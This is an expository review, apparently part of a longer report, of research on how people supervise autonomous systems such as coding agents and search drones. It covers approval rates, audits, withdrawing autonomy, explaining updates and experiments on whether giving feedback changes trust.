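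An independent audit avoids some of these problems. A second expert reviews a random sample of decisions, including those nobody questioned at the time, without knowing what the first operator did. This measures the error rate directly and can reveal kinds of error nobody thought to plant. But it takes a lot of expert time, since even a sample of 300 with no errors only lowers the upper bound on the error rate to 1%. The auditor may also miss the same errors as the operator if both see the same blurred image.

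### How people supervise coding agents

The largest public records of how people adjust their supervision come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which reads and edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. At the time, users had to approve each action unless they chose to approve everything automatically, and they could interrupt the agent while it worked.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with about 10 sessions to around 9% among experienced users. A turn is the work an agent does between starting and stopping. Anthropic interprets this as users shifting from checking each action beforehand to watching the work and stepping in when something goes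 wrong. The Decoder put more weight on how small the rise in interruptions was compared with how much more freedom users gave the agent.

Anthropic mentions other possible explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and new users may approve each action only because that is the default. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months are also unlikely to be typical of everyone who starts. Users also interrupt for reasons other than correcting the agent. They most often did so to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of cases), but 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

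Figures from Anthropic's own staff are more informative because they include how often the agent succeeded. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. A real improvement therefore plausibly explains at least part of the fall. But Claude itself judged whether each task had succeeded, and the success rate covered only the hardest tasks, while the intervention average covered all sessions.

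Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests for permission to take an action. Most of those actions were probably safe, so the figure alone does not show that users were careless. To test how carefully people check, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

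The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Those who approved requests quickly may also have reached their fiftieth sooner, which would explain some of the decline. The company published the results to support a new default, in which an automated check replaces most requests. That check blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, a catch rate near 13.6% would make most records of approval much weaker evidence. Three hundred decisions without a reported error would then put an upper bound of about 7% on the error rate, instead of 1%.

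The result also casts doubt on a common kind of promotion rule. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a practitioner's proposal to give an agent more autonomy once people approve roughly 95% of its proposals unchanged. With a 97% approval rate, Claude Code's users would pass the agent under this rule on almost any evidence. Yet they rejected 39% of the plans that it presented before starting work. Some users may have changed their minds rather than found a mistake, but the contrast suggests that people pay more attention to a few questions about important choices than to a hundred about routine ones.

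Usage data can show how much people rely on a system and how this changes with experience. To show that their trust is justified, the data would also have to include which decisions were right and whether people supervised more closely where the agent made more errors. In Anthropic's data on business customers' agents, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on the most complex, which gives some reason for concern. Approving every step of a long task is impractical, so less involvement may be sensible if people check the finished work, but the data don't show whether they do.

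### Withdrawing autonomy

A system that was reliable enough to act alone can become too unreliable to do so, for example after a bad update or a change in the weather. Competence-aware systems handle this poorly. The exploration rule that Basich and colleagues use only adds autonomy levels to the permitted list, and a system that acts unsupervised no longer gets the feedback that would show it has become worse. Someone therefore has to keep auditing a sample of its decisions after it no longer needs approval.

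Weber and Taneja deliberately make promotion harder than demotion. A person must authorize a promotion, but demotion is automatic if the correction rate gets too high or the agent encounters material too unlike what it has learned. *Soei* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for coding agents, which would lose a level of autonomy on one class of task if, for example, a new model did worse on tests replayed from past work. Making promotion harder makes sense when a mistaken promotion could kill someone and a mistaken demotion only wastes some of the operator's time.

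A demotion rule still has to allow for chance. A drone with an error rate of 1% will make about three errors in 300 decisions, so withdrawing its autonomy after every error would make its level change constantly. If engineers instead withdrew it after eight errors in 300 audited decisions, they would demote a drone with a 1% error rate only about 1% of the time, and one whose error rate had risen to 4% about 91% of the time. For the most dangerous errors, such as failing to give way to a helicopter, a single error is enough reason to restore supervision in that situation while they investigate. The drone can go on searching open ground alone.

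Withdrawing autonomy also depends on having people ready to take over. If one faulty update led a search team to withdraw autonomy from 50 drones, the team could face a backlog like Waymo's during the San Francisco power failure. If each operator could handle two drones, the team would immediately need 25 operators. With only five, it would have to land 40 drones.

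## Showing people what their feedback changed

After an update, the drone's engineers have test results for both versions, but the operator usually has only what she sees while she works. If the drone now flies past pale boulders, it may have learned to recognize them or to ignore anything pale, and both would look the same to her. Unless someone shows her which it learned, she has no good reason to trust the drone more or less than before.

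### Why a change is hard to notice

Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, calls this problem "update opacity", meaning that users can't understand how or why an update changed a system's behavior. For example, a doctor might accept a diagnostic system's answer for one patient, then get a different diagnosis after an update for a second patient with the same relevant details. The doctor can't assume that the newer answer is right, because retraining on more data sometimes makes a model less accurate. A doctor who works at two hospitals could see the same discrepancy on a single day if each hospital updates its own copy of the system. Hatherley considers remedies including reports that are updated along with the model and updates that stay compatible with the old version, but each has significant limits or risks.

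People may not notice that a system has changed. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) had 252 people use face recognition to look for matches to Civil War portraits. Each person did eight searches, and for each one the software picked either an old model or a much more accurate new one without telling them. The old model returned an average of 378 results and the new one 20. Yet when people compared each search with the one before, they were right about whether the model had changed only 48.87% of the time, about the same as chance.

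People thought the model had changed in 57% of the cases where it had and 62% of the cases where it hadn't. The portrait usually changed between searches too, so they may have mistaken a difference between portraits for a difference between models. The drone's operator has the same difficulty. If the drone misses a walker on a new hillside in worse light, she can't tell whether the update or the new conditions caused the miss.

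People rated the new model as more accurate without knowing which one they were using, but they gained little from it. They found 63% of the true matches in their results, up from 56%, and accepted false matches about as often as before.

### Announcing an update

Telling people about an update saves them from having to notice it themselves, but may encourage them to assume that it helped. Garcia-Rada and colleagues found in nine studies that people think revised things are better even without any real improvement, according to the abstract of their 2019 working paper, *The Revision Bias*, in National Affairs' *Department of Duh*. In one study, observers preferred original résumés falsely labeled as revisions to revised ones falsely labeled as originals. A drone operator may be even more inclined to favor an update that her own correction prompted.

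A bare announcement also leaves people to guess what changed. In a second study, Mohanty and colleagues recruited ten regular users of Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website for identifying old portraits. The users knew that a "new model" was available and could switch between it and the old one. Over two weeks, they preferred the new model for 54 photos, the old one for 27 and a combination for 19. They had conflicting theories about the difference. One user thought the new model concentrated on eyes and nose shape, another thought it concentrated on facial hair, and a third thought it read words written on the photos. Some found it faster, although both models took the same time. The researchers conclude that a notice should describe how an update affects the user's work. That is plausible, but they didn't test a more detailed notice.

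Explaining each decision can create another problem. In *Watch Out for Updates* (Wang and Yin, 2023), people judged whether mushrooms were poisonous or whether borrowers would default, with advice from an AI model. Midway through, an update changed the model's explanations but not its recommendations. Participants noticed the new explanations, but there was no reliable evidence that they followed the advice more or less often. On the loan task, where they had some knowledge of their own, their stated trust depended on whether the new explanations fitted what they already believed. An update could therefore make the drone's operator say she trusts the drone more just by giving her explanations that better fit her beliefs, even if its decisions stay the same.

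### Finding where two policies differ

A more direct approach is to show how the old and new policies act in the same situation. They will act the same way in most situations, so someone has to find the ones where they differ.

Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, automated this search. Their software runs one policy in a simulator and checks at every step what the other would do. When the two choose different actions, the software lets the second policy act for a few steps and records where it ends up. The software then resumes the first policy until the next disagreement. Afterwards the policies swap roles, because each leads into different situations.

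This can produce far more disagreements than anyone could watch, so the software ranks them by their consequences:

importance = |value of where policy A ends up − value of where policy B ends up|

Each value is the sum of the two policies' estimates, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If one drone passes a tree on the left and the other on the right, they end up in nearly the same place, so the importance is close to zero. If one ends up hovering over a possible person, which both policies rate 0.9, and the other over bare rock, which both rate 0.2, the importance is 1.8 − 0.4 = 1.4.

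In the main experiment, 74 people tried to pick the better of two agents playing Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a road and a river. Some saw the five most important disagreements between the agents from each agent's games, with both agents on screen. Others saw a separate set of highlights for each agent. The people who saw disagreements chose correctly more often for all three pairs of agents, but they were no more confident or satisfied. Separate highlights misled people about the best agent, apparently because one clip showed its frog hopping between logs in a way that looked indecisive.

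However, the ranking can miss the kind of regression that matters most. Suppose the old drone stops for a walker in a pale jacket and the new one flies on. The old policy rates the result of stopping 0.9 and the result of flying on 0.5, while the new policy rates them 0.5 and 0.9. The two ratings for each result add up to 1.4, so the importance is zero and the operator never sees the clip. The method works best when both policies rate the same result lower.

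### Five rounds of corrections

In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) tested side-by-side displays on people who had given the feedback themselves. The 280 participants corrected an agent that moved around a grid, collecting colored balls and avoiding lava. The agent gained 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 for a red ball, 3 for lava and 0.1 for each step. Before they began, participants passed a short quiz on the rules and played three games.

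In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent play one board and gave the action they preferred wherever they disagreed with its choice. The software used these corrections to choose among six policies rather than to train the agent further. The researchers had trained the policies in advance with different priorities, such as how strongly to avoid lava. From the policies close to the current one, the software picked the one that matched the most corrections so far. What participants saw next depended on their group.

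| Group | People | After each update |
|---|---|---|
| Notice only | 69 | A message that the agent had changed |
| Same board | 62 | Both versions on the board they had corrected |
| Random board | 76 | Both versions on a board picked at random |
| Largest difference | 73 | Both versions on the board where their scores differed most |

The notice-only group got every update automatically. The others chose between the old version and the new one, after a warning that updates can make an agent worse.

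The automatic updates improved the agent's score on the corrected board 74% of the time, but raised its average score over a fixed set of 18 boards only 65% of the time. At least 9% of the updates therefore helped on the corrected board without raising the average, and these would look like successes in a replay of that board.

The researchers scored each choice on two measures: whether it was right for the corrected board, and whether it was right for the average of the 18. People who saw the same board did best on the first measure. When the update had helped on that board, they were right 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for people who saw the largest difference. People who saw the largest difference did best on the second measure, mostly because they were better at rejecting bad updates. They correctly rejected 72.7% of the updates that failed to raise the average, compared with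 42.0% for people who saw the same board.

If 35 of every 100 updates fail in this way, as in the notice-only group, someone who sees only the corrected board will accept about 20 of those 35, and someone who sees the largest difference will accept about 10. The tests treated each person's several choices as independent, so they somewhat overstate the certainty, but a gap of 30 percentage points is probably too large for that to explain.

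After the last round, participants chose whether to play the next game themselves or let the agent play it, with a bonus that depended on the score. The people who had seen the largest differences chose the agent most often, but their rate was significantly higher only when compared with the random-board group (p = 0.02). Comparisons with the same-board and notice-only groups fell short of the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.068 and 0.078), even with one-sided tests, which check only for a difference in the predicted direction.

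Among people who had seen the largest differences, those who delegated to their agents had better agents than those who didn't. This is better evidence that trust followed ability than the amount of delegation is, and no other group showed the pattern. The group that saw the largest differences also ended up with the best agents, averaging 9.77, compared with 9.02 for the random-board group and 8.11 for the notice-only group. The last comparison is not quite a fair test of the notice, however, because the notice-only group could not refuse a bad update.

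People's opinions of the displays did not match these results. The same-board group agreed most strongly that the display showed how their feedback had changed the agent, with an average rating of 5.06, against 4.55 in the largest-difference group. Overall satisfaction was about the same. A designer who relied on a user survey might therefore choose the replay, even though the group that saw it accepted most of the bad updates.

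The study's conditions differ greatly from those of operating a real drone. The participants were members of the public recruited online, and the researchers deliberately made the agent's mistakes easy to spot. An experienced operator would know better which failures matter, but the drone's mistakes might be harder to see. The six policies in the study also had distinct priorities, so they were easier to tell apart than two versions of a drone's policy might be if the update changed only one decision in a thousand.

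The choice of board is a more serious limitation. The software picked the board with the largest difference using the same scoring rule that defined success, so it effectively had the answers. A search drone has no such score for a real flight. Its engineers could use recorded or simulated searches in which they know where the walker is, but the display would then miss whatever their other tests miss.

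### Reviewing an update with the operator

These results suggest a procedure for the drone. After its operator has dismissed several boulders and the engineers have trained a candidate, they would go through the update with her between flights:

1. Replay a boulder she dismissed, with the old and new versions side by side.
2. Show the largest differences in other situations, such as a walker in a pale jacket.
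3. State what got worse, for example that the drone now gives way to helicopters in 90% of cases instead of 99%.
4. Let her refuse the update.

The study tested replays and largest differences on separate groups. Solomon and colleagues suggest combining them, which seems sensible because the replay shows the operator that her correction had an effect and the largest differences show its side effects. Nobody has tested whether people who see both would weigh them correctly. They might still give a convincing replay of the boulder more weight than a less familiar clip of the walker.

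The second step should include the largest loss as well as the largest gain. Suppose an update gains 10 points on one board and loses 1 point on each of the other 17. The average falls by about 0.4 points, but the board with the largest difference shows only the gain. This may be one reason people who saw such boards still accepted more than a quarter of the bad updates.

The third step is an inference, because people in the study were warned that an update might do harm but never told what harm a particular update had done. Engineers who test each task separately already have figures for this harm. A figure for helicopters covers many more cases than a clip can.

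Every group in the study but one could refuse the update. That group also saw no comparison, so the effect of the right to refuse is unknown. The right is also harder to arrange outside an experiment. If the whole fleet shares one policy, a single operator's refusal would block the update for everyone, while letting each operator choose would leave different drones behaving differently. The engineers could instead investigate any refusal before releasing the update.

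### Motion, questions, screens and touch

A robot can also show what it has learned while a person is still teaching it. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia et al., 2023) divides the methods into implicit ones, in which people infer what the robot has learned from its ordinary behavior, and explicit ones, which add a signal meant to tell them.

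A robot's questions can show people what it has learned. If a robot arm asks a person to choose between two movements that both pick up a chair leg but carry it to different places, the person can infer that it has learned to grasp the leg but not where to put it. A person who corrects an arm by hand can also feel how strongly it resists. Teachers can see the effect of each correction when the robot updates immediately, but if it learns from a whole batch, they may not know which correction caused a change. Safety checks that require corrections to be batched therefore make the cause of a change harder to identify.

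Different explicit signals suit different kinds of information. A screen or an augmented-reality headset, which overlays images on the wearer's view, can show a planned path. Lights can show that a robot needs help, and a vibrating wristband can alert someone who is looking elsewhere. One system wrapped inflatable pads around a robot arm and inflated them at the joint the robot was unsure how to move. Spoken explanations work too, though one experiment found that people identified errors in a robot's policy more accurately after short, focused explanations than after longer ones. More elaborate equipment doesn't always help, since people in another experiment preferred augmented reality to an ordinary screen but missed errors just as often with both.

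Habibian and colleagues also ran a small trial in which 12 people taught an arm to assemble a chair by moving it to the right positions. Each person taught it in three ways: with no signal except its motion, with a screen, and with a headset and wristband. The screen showed the points the arm planned to reach, in green if it was confident and in red if it was not. The headset showed the points in the workspace itself, and the wristband squeezed when the arm was unsure.

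When people saw only the arm's motion, they were wrong 35% of the time about which chair leg it was reaching for, so they corrected it for a task it wasn't attempting. They never made this mistake with either explicit display. The arm also learned better with the displays, and it placed the legs most accurately after people used the headset and wristband. This is good evidence, though from few people, that showing people a robot's intentions leads to better feedback.

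The evidence on trust is weaker. The review finds that communication generally increases trust or something close to it, but the studies measure trust differently, and the researchers don't claim that communication always increases any one kind. In the chair trial, people reported clearly more trust with the screen than with motion alone. The robot was most accurate with the headset and wristband, but they produced no statistically clear gain in trust. Several people found the headset heavy and uncomfortable, which may have affected their ratings of the robot.

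A display can also show that a robot is confident when it is wrong. The arm's red and green points came from several copies of its model, all trained on the same person's corrections. A point was green if the copies chose similar actions. If a wrong correction misled all the copies in the same way, the point would still be green, and the teacher would see her own mistake shown as something the robot had learned confidently.

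## What experiments find about giving feedback and trust

When the drone's operator dismisses a boulder, she does a little work, she may come to believe that she has influenced the drone, and the drone may later behave differently. Any of these could change how much she trusts the drone. Most experiments on feedback and trust vary only one or two of them, which is partly why their results appear to conflict.

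### Reasons to expect more trust

People tend to trust decision-makers who listen to them. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, summarize two psychology studies of this effect. In one, by Korsgaard, Schweiger and Sapienza (1995), members of decision-making teams trusted a leader more if the leader actively considered their input, and were more confident that the team had decided correctly. In the other, by Van den Bos, Vermunt and Wilke (1996), people trusted a decision procedure more, and thought it fairer, if they could contribute to it. In both studies, contributing lowered people's trust if the decision-maker ignored what they said. By analogy, the operator should trust the drone more if it stops alerting her to boulders, and less if she has to keep dismissing the same one. The analogy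 may not hold, because much of what people value may be the respect a leader shows by listening, which a software update doesn't show.

People often stop using an algorithm after they learn that it makes mistakes, even when it forecasts better than they do. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) had participants choose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm, with money at stake. Participants were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better as a result. They still preferred the adjustable algorithm when they could make only very limited changes, so a small amount of control may be enough to make people willing to use an imperfect algorithm.

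*Putting a human in the loop* reports a smaller effect from letting people adjust an algorithm's recommendations. Participants learned that a person and an algorithm were equally accurate on average, then chose which to get recommendations from. They chose the algorithm 66% of the time when they could not adjust its recommendation and 73% when they could. But letting them adjust the recommendations made their decisions less accurate. This is compatible with Dietvorst's result, because those participants gained by replacing their own weaker forecasts with better ones. Switching between equally accurate sources doesn't improve accuracy, and people's adjustments can still reduce it.

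Both experiments measured reliance rather than trust. Participants in both also adjusted individual outputs, much as an operator might adjust the drone's path on one flight. When she teaches the drone, however, her feedback has to keep affecting the decisions it later makes without her.

### Correcting plain mistakes

Honeycutt and colleagues expected people to trust a system more if it improved after they gave it feedback, and less if it didn't. To test this, they had 153 online workers review 90 photographs in three rounds of 30. The researchers had drawn boxes around the human faces by hand, but presented them as the output of a face detector. In 18 of the photographs, they deliberately boxed something that wasn't a face or left a face unboxed.

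One group only marked each image as right or wrong, while the other also had to fix the boxes. The researchers told the first group that their answers would go to the research team, and the second that the system would learn from their corrections between rounds. A 45-second wait, supposedly for the update, made the learning more believable. What participants did had no effect on the detector's accuracy. Over the three rounds, it rose from 70% to 90% for some people in each group, and for others it stayed at 80% or fell from 90% to 70%.

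Afterwards, participants rated how far they agreed that the detector performed reliably, that its outputs were as good as a highly competent person's, and that it was easy to follow. Those who had corrected boxes trusted the detector less, and thought it less accurate, than those who had only marked images. The difference in trust was modest, accounting for about 5% of the variation in scores. It did not depend on whether the detector had improved, although the researchers had expected it to.

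Participants noticed the improvement. Those who saw accuracy rise rated the change far more favorably than those who saw it fall, but they did not trust the detector measurably more. This is partly reasonable, because everyone had seen 18 errors in total, so the session as a whole gave no reason to prefer one detector to another. But someone deciding whether to rely on a detector for the next batch had reason to prefer the one that had just got 90% of its images right over the one that had got only 70%.

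The two groups differed both in the work they did and in what they believed about the system, so the experiment could not show which difference lowered trust. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) separated these factors in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*. They reused the original data from people who saw a constant 80% accuracy and had either only marked images or corrected boxes. They then recruited one group that corrected boxes without being told that the system would learn, and another that only marked images but was told that it would. The combined data covered 107 people.

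Telling people that the system would learn had no significant effect on any measure. Compared with people who only marked images, people who corrected boxes thought the detector had changed for the worse. The difference in their estimates of its accuracy just missed significance (p = 0.050), and their scores on the trust scale did not differ significantly. According to the paper's abstract, however, giving feedback lowered trust where there was an objectively correct answer. The 2020 experiment found this, but the enlarged one did not reproduce it.

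The enlarged experiment did not refute the 2020 finding that correcting boxes lowers trust. If the effect is as large as it seemed in 2020, an experiment with 107 people would miss it about a third of the time. The enlarged experiment was also a weak test of whether feeling heard affects trust. Participants told that the system would learn rated how correctly it used their feedback at only 4.71 out of 7 on average, and its accuracy stayed at 80%, so they saw no benefit from their work.

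### Feedback that is partly a matter of opinion

The 2026 paper also describes two experiments with text. A simple program sorted textbook passages into history and computer science, and highlighted the five words that had contributed most to its choice. Each passage had a definite subject, but people could reasonably disagree about which five words best identified it. One group believed they were only checking the program's quality. A second group corrected its choices and rated its words, believing it would learn from their feedback. A third group also replaced the words with better ones. The program sorted 80% of passages correctly in every round, whatever participants did.

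Honeycutt and colleagues ran this experiment first with 144 online workers and then with 94 computer science students. In both experiments, the three groups showed no significant differences in their trust, their estimates of the program's accuracy or their ratings of its words.

Yet people in every group thought the program became more accurate from the first round to the last. The second experiment varied the order of the passages, which ruled out an unlucky order as the cause. Giving feedback cannot be the cause either, because the group that only checked quality had the same impression. The researchers suggest that people gradually changed their idea of how to sort the passages to match how the program sorted them. A drone operator might likewise report that the drone had improved when she had only become used to it.

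None of the systems in these image and text experiments learned from its users. The researchers had a good reason for the deception. If a system really learns, people may trust it more simply because it has improved, which makes the effect of giving feedback hard to isolate. But because the systems didn't learn, the experiments can't show how people respond when their own corrections make a system better or worse.

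### Training search teams, a ground robot and a household robot

Two experiments by Gutzwiller and Reeder are closer to the drone's case because they involved unmanned vehicles searching an area. The search plans came from neuroevolution, a method that creates many neural networks, keeps the most successful and varies them to produce the next generation. In the interactive version, people also selected the behavior they preferred as it evolved.

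Gutzwiller and Reeder (2017), in *Human interactive machine learning for trust in teams of autonomous robots*, found that participants chose interactively trained plans over plans evolved without human input, but trusted the trained plans slightly less. Yurkovich (2020) points out in *This Is My Robot* that participants rated plans somebody else had trained, which is one possible reason for the lower trust.

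Results were more favorable in the later experiment, *Dancing With Algorithms* (Gutzwiller and Reeder, 2021), where participants preferred the interactively trained behaviors and trusted them more. These behaviors only approached the performance of those evolved without people, so better searching does not explain the extra trust. In both experiments, participants could tell the two kinds of behavior apart. They may have trusted the interactive kind because it searched more like a person, which could make it easier to supervise. But if they just liked the style, their trust had little to do with how well the vehicles searched.

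Yurkovich studied whether people would trust a robot more if they had trained it themselves. Forty infantry Marines played a video game in which they drove a small tracked robot through hallways and rooms. Roughly half believed they were teaching the robot, and an on-screen diagram of a neural network changed after each exercise. The others believed that they were learning what the robot could do and that engineers had programmed its autonomous mode. Each Marine then did a counting task on one screen while another showed video from a real robot searching a courtyard and a building.

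A hidden operator drove the robot, which was not autonomous and had learned nothing. For the Marines who thought they had trained it, the operator copied some of their choices from the game, such as how fast to cross the courtyard and whether to inspect a box. For the others, he drove the same way every time. The experiment therefore tested the combined effect of believing one has trained a robot and seeing some apparent signs of that training.

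Before the search, the Marines chose between remote control and autonomous mode. Of the 19 who thought they had trained the robot, 12 (63%) chose autonomous mode, compared with 9 of the 21 who didn't (43%). This difference was not significant (p = 0.167), and with so few people the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 10 percentage points to a rise of about 50. Average trust afterwards was 4.79 out of 7 in the first group and 4.96 in the second, and this difference was not significant either. Both groups glanced at the robot's video about 37 times.

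The Marines who thought they were teaching were willing to spend longer on the game, 19 minutes on average compared with 15, but there is no clear sign that this belief made them trust the robot more. Every Marine ended up with the autonomous mode, a flaw that may have blurred the results. The researchers told those who had asked for remote control that the controller was broken.

In *Continual Learning through Human-Robot Interaction* (Ayub, De Francesco and colleagues, 2023), the robot actually learned from people. Sixty students each taught it 25 household objects, five per session over five sessions, by placing an object in front of its camera and typing a name. They then tested it by asking it to point to objects on a table. Twenty students taught each of three versions of the robot. The first trained only on the latest session's objects, so it tended to forget earlier ones. The second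 kept a separate summary of each object, which protected what it had already learned. The third retrained on all the objects it had been shown.

After every session, the students answered six questions about trust, which gave a score from 1 to 5.

| Version of the robot | Accuracy, first session | Accuracy, last session | Trust, first session | Trust, last session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on new objects | About 50% | About 25% | 2.52 | 1.51 |
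| Kept a summary of each object | About 50% | About 50% | 3.07 | 2.74 |
| Retrained on everything | About 60% | About 45% | 2.85 | 2.61 |
| All three | – | – | 2.81 | 2.29 |

The average for all 60 students fell from 2.81 to 2.29, but about two thirds of that fall came from the version that forgot. For the other two versions, the difference between the first and last sessions was not statistically significant.

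Low trust was appropriate here because even the better versions pointed to the wrong object about half the time. Both had scored above 90% in earlier tests on prepared data or with researchers as teachers. The students showed each object only about five times and chose the names and camera angles themselves. An expert who knows the work but not the learning method may have the same difficulty.

The study had no group that used the robot without teaching it, so it can't show whether teaching raised or lowered trust. Ayub and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Chi and Malle in which people's trust grew as they taught a simulated robot, even though it followed a script and learned nothing from them. People may therefore trust a robot that convincingly appears to learn more than one that really learns but does so badly.

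### Why the results conflict

Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting an error makes it easier to remember. In the 2020 experiment, agreeing with the detector was quick but fixing a box took effort, so people may have remembered the errors better. If, for example, each error counted twice as much in memory as a success, the detector's 72 right answers and 18 wrong ones would feel like 72 and 36, and its accuracy would seem to be 67% instead of 80%.

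The enlarged image experiment gives this idea some support, because correcting boxes worsened people's impression of how the detector had changed, while believing that the detector learned did not. But neither experiment tested what participants remembered, and annoyance at the extra work could have had the same effect. Seeing errors may also be enough to lower trust. *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* describes research by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people with experience of an automated aid tended to stop using it, even when it outperformed them. This tendency disappeared when they received continuous feedback comparing the aid's performance with their own.

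Memorable errors would be a bigger problem for a system that chooses its own questions. Suppose the drone makes 1,000 decisions, 50 of them wrong. It asks the operator about the 100 it is least sure of, and these include 40 of the errors. The drone is right 95% of the time overall but only 60% of the time on the decisions she sees, and this gap widens as it gets better at asking about its likely mistakes. If she judges the drone by the decisions she sees, she will trust it far too little.

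Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that the text experiments may have shown no loss of trust because controlling a matter of taste feels different from correcting a mistake. They cite a study by Parra and Brusilovsky of software that recommends research papers, in which users who could adjust how it weighed different factors rated the same recommendations as more relevant. On this view, the drone's operator might enjoy setting how cautiously it flies near trees, but lose patience with it after repeatedly dismissing boulders it flagged by mistake.

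Forecasting doesn't fit this explanation well. A forecast has a right answer, yet Dietvorst and colleagues found that people used an algorithm more when they could adjust it. The difference may be whether people can see that the machine is wrong. Adjusting a forecast can feel like a contribution because the outcome isn't known yet, whereas deleting a box from a picture of an animal is cleaning up an obvious error. Honeycutt and colleagues also made feedback compulsory, and people may resent corrections more when they are required to make them.

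The text experiments also differed from the image experiments in ways unrelated to taste. The text program showed people some of its reasons, but the face detector did not. Participants also rated the highlighted words in every passage, whether or not the program had sorted it correctly, so their effort was not concentrated on its errors. If effort makes errors memorable, this alone could explain why trust did not fall. The researchers acknowledge that they did not vary subjectivity directly. The enlarged image experiment also found no significant loss of trust, so the contrast that taste is supposed to explain depends mainly on the 2020 result.

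The household-robot study can't separate the effect of visible forgetting on trust from that of low accuracy, because the version that forgot also became the least accurate. Forgetting is the obvious explanation for the lower trust, since a teacher who sees the robot fail on a cup it recognized last week has evidence that her work did not last. But people might have distrusted a robot just as much if it had scored 25% from the start. After the first session, when this version and the second were about equally accurate, the students who taught this one already gave lower trust scores than those who taught the second. Many of them also mostly tested new objects in later sessions, so they would have seen less of the forgetting.

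People trusted a robot more after seeing it correct a mistake. In *Repairing Human Trust by Promptly Correcting Robot Mistakes* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2021), 252 online participants watched short videos of a robot arm making a mistake, such as reaching for the wrong place, and described the problem in words. Their average trust was between 1.25 and 1.6 out of 5 before the robot corrected itself, and about 4.2 afterwards. The study did not include a robot that recovered without help, so the rise may reflect the successful ending more than the participants' part in it. Participants rated only successful corrections, although the method avoided failure only 67% of the time. Their trust might have been much lower after a failed correction.

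A system that keeps changing may also be harder to predict. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) describes two studies in which professionals came to trust imperfect systems as they learned to anticipate them. Dancers learned how an unpredictable robot tended to behave, and logistics workers learned what an AI planning system would suggest and when to make small adjustments. An update could make this knowledge out of date, even if it made the system more accurate.

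Their own experiment provides only weak evidence for this. A robot arm helped 54 people solve puzzles and failed three times, either in the same way each time or in three different ways. The pattern of failures had no significant effect on trust (p = 0.36), although the abstract suggests it did. People who saw different failures rated the robot as less intelligent after the second one, but this difference disappeared by the third. The robot did not learn, so the experiment did not test how people respond to updates. The 2020 face detector did appear to change, and people trusted it about equally whether its accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same.

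### Ratings, choices and working experts

The findings conflict partly because the researchers measured different things. The most consistent gains were in people's choice to use a system, either an adjustable algorithm or an interactively trained search plan. The clearest loss, in the 2020 image experiment, was in how people felt about the system and how accurate they thought it was. The text experiments and the household-robot study also measured feelings, using questionnaires. They did not test whether people would rely on the system when the outcome mattered.

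Measures of choice and trust can give different results, even for the same people. In the 2017 search experiment, participants chose the interactively trained plans more often but trusted them slightly less. The Marines' results showed the same pattern, though neither difference was significant. Someone may reasonably choose a system she doubts if she likes the alternative even less or expects to be able to correct the system she chose.

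Very little can also change how much people say they trust a robot. In Tabatabaei and colleagues' experiment, people trusted the robot more if it acknowledged failing to pick up a piece or putting one in the wrong place. Sometimes it named the mistake and corrected it. Other times it said only that something might have gone wrong, apologized and left the person to fix it. Trust did not differ significantly between the two responses, although only the first showed that the robot could recover.

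None of these measures is enough to show justified trust, because none records whether people accepted the system's right decisions and rejected its wrong ones. Dietvorst's participants made better forecasts when they could adjust the algorithm, so relying on it helped on average, but they may not have been able to tell its good forecasts from its bad ones. The household-robot study comes closer in one respect, because trust fell most for the version whose accuracy fell most. The match was rough, though, since trust in the second version fell slightly while its accuracy held steady. In the experiment on policy updates by Solomon and colleagues, people in one group who let the agent play for them tended to have better agents, but they were online volunteers playing a simple game.

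Most participants in the other studies were also online workers or students. The Marines were the likely users of a robot like the one they tested, but they had prepared with a video game, and the robot did not learn from them. The logistics workers were professionals using a system in their field. According to Tabatabaei and colleagues' description of that study, the workers' trust grew over time, but that does not mean it matched the system's performance more closely. None of the studies reported here shows that giving live feedback made working experts' trust better match what a system could do.

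Experts may respond differently from the people in these experiments. Honeycutt and colleagues cite earlier work in which experts were more likely than novices to examine a system's outputs and to base their reliance on its accuracy. This could help a drone operator recognize when the drone has really improved. But she would also notice and correct mistakes that a novice would miss, and if correcting errors makes them memorable, she would remember more of them.
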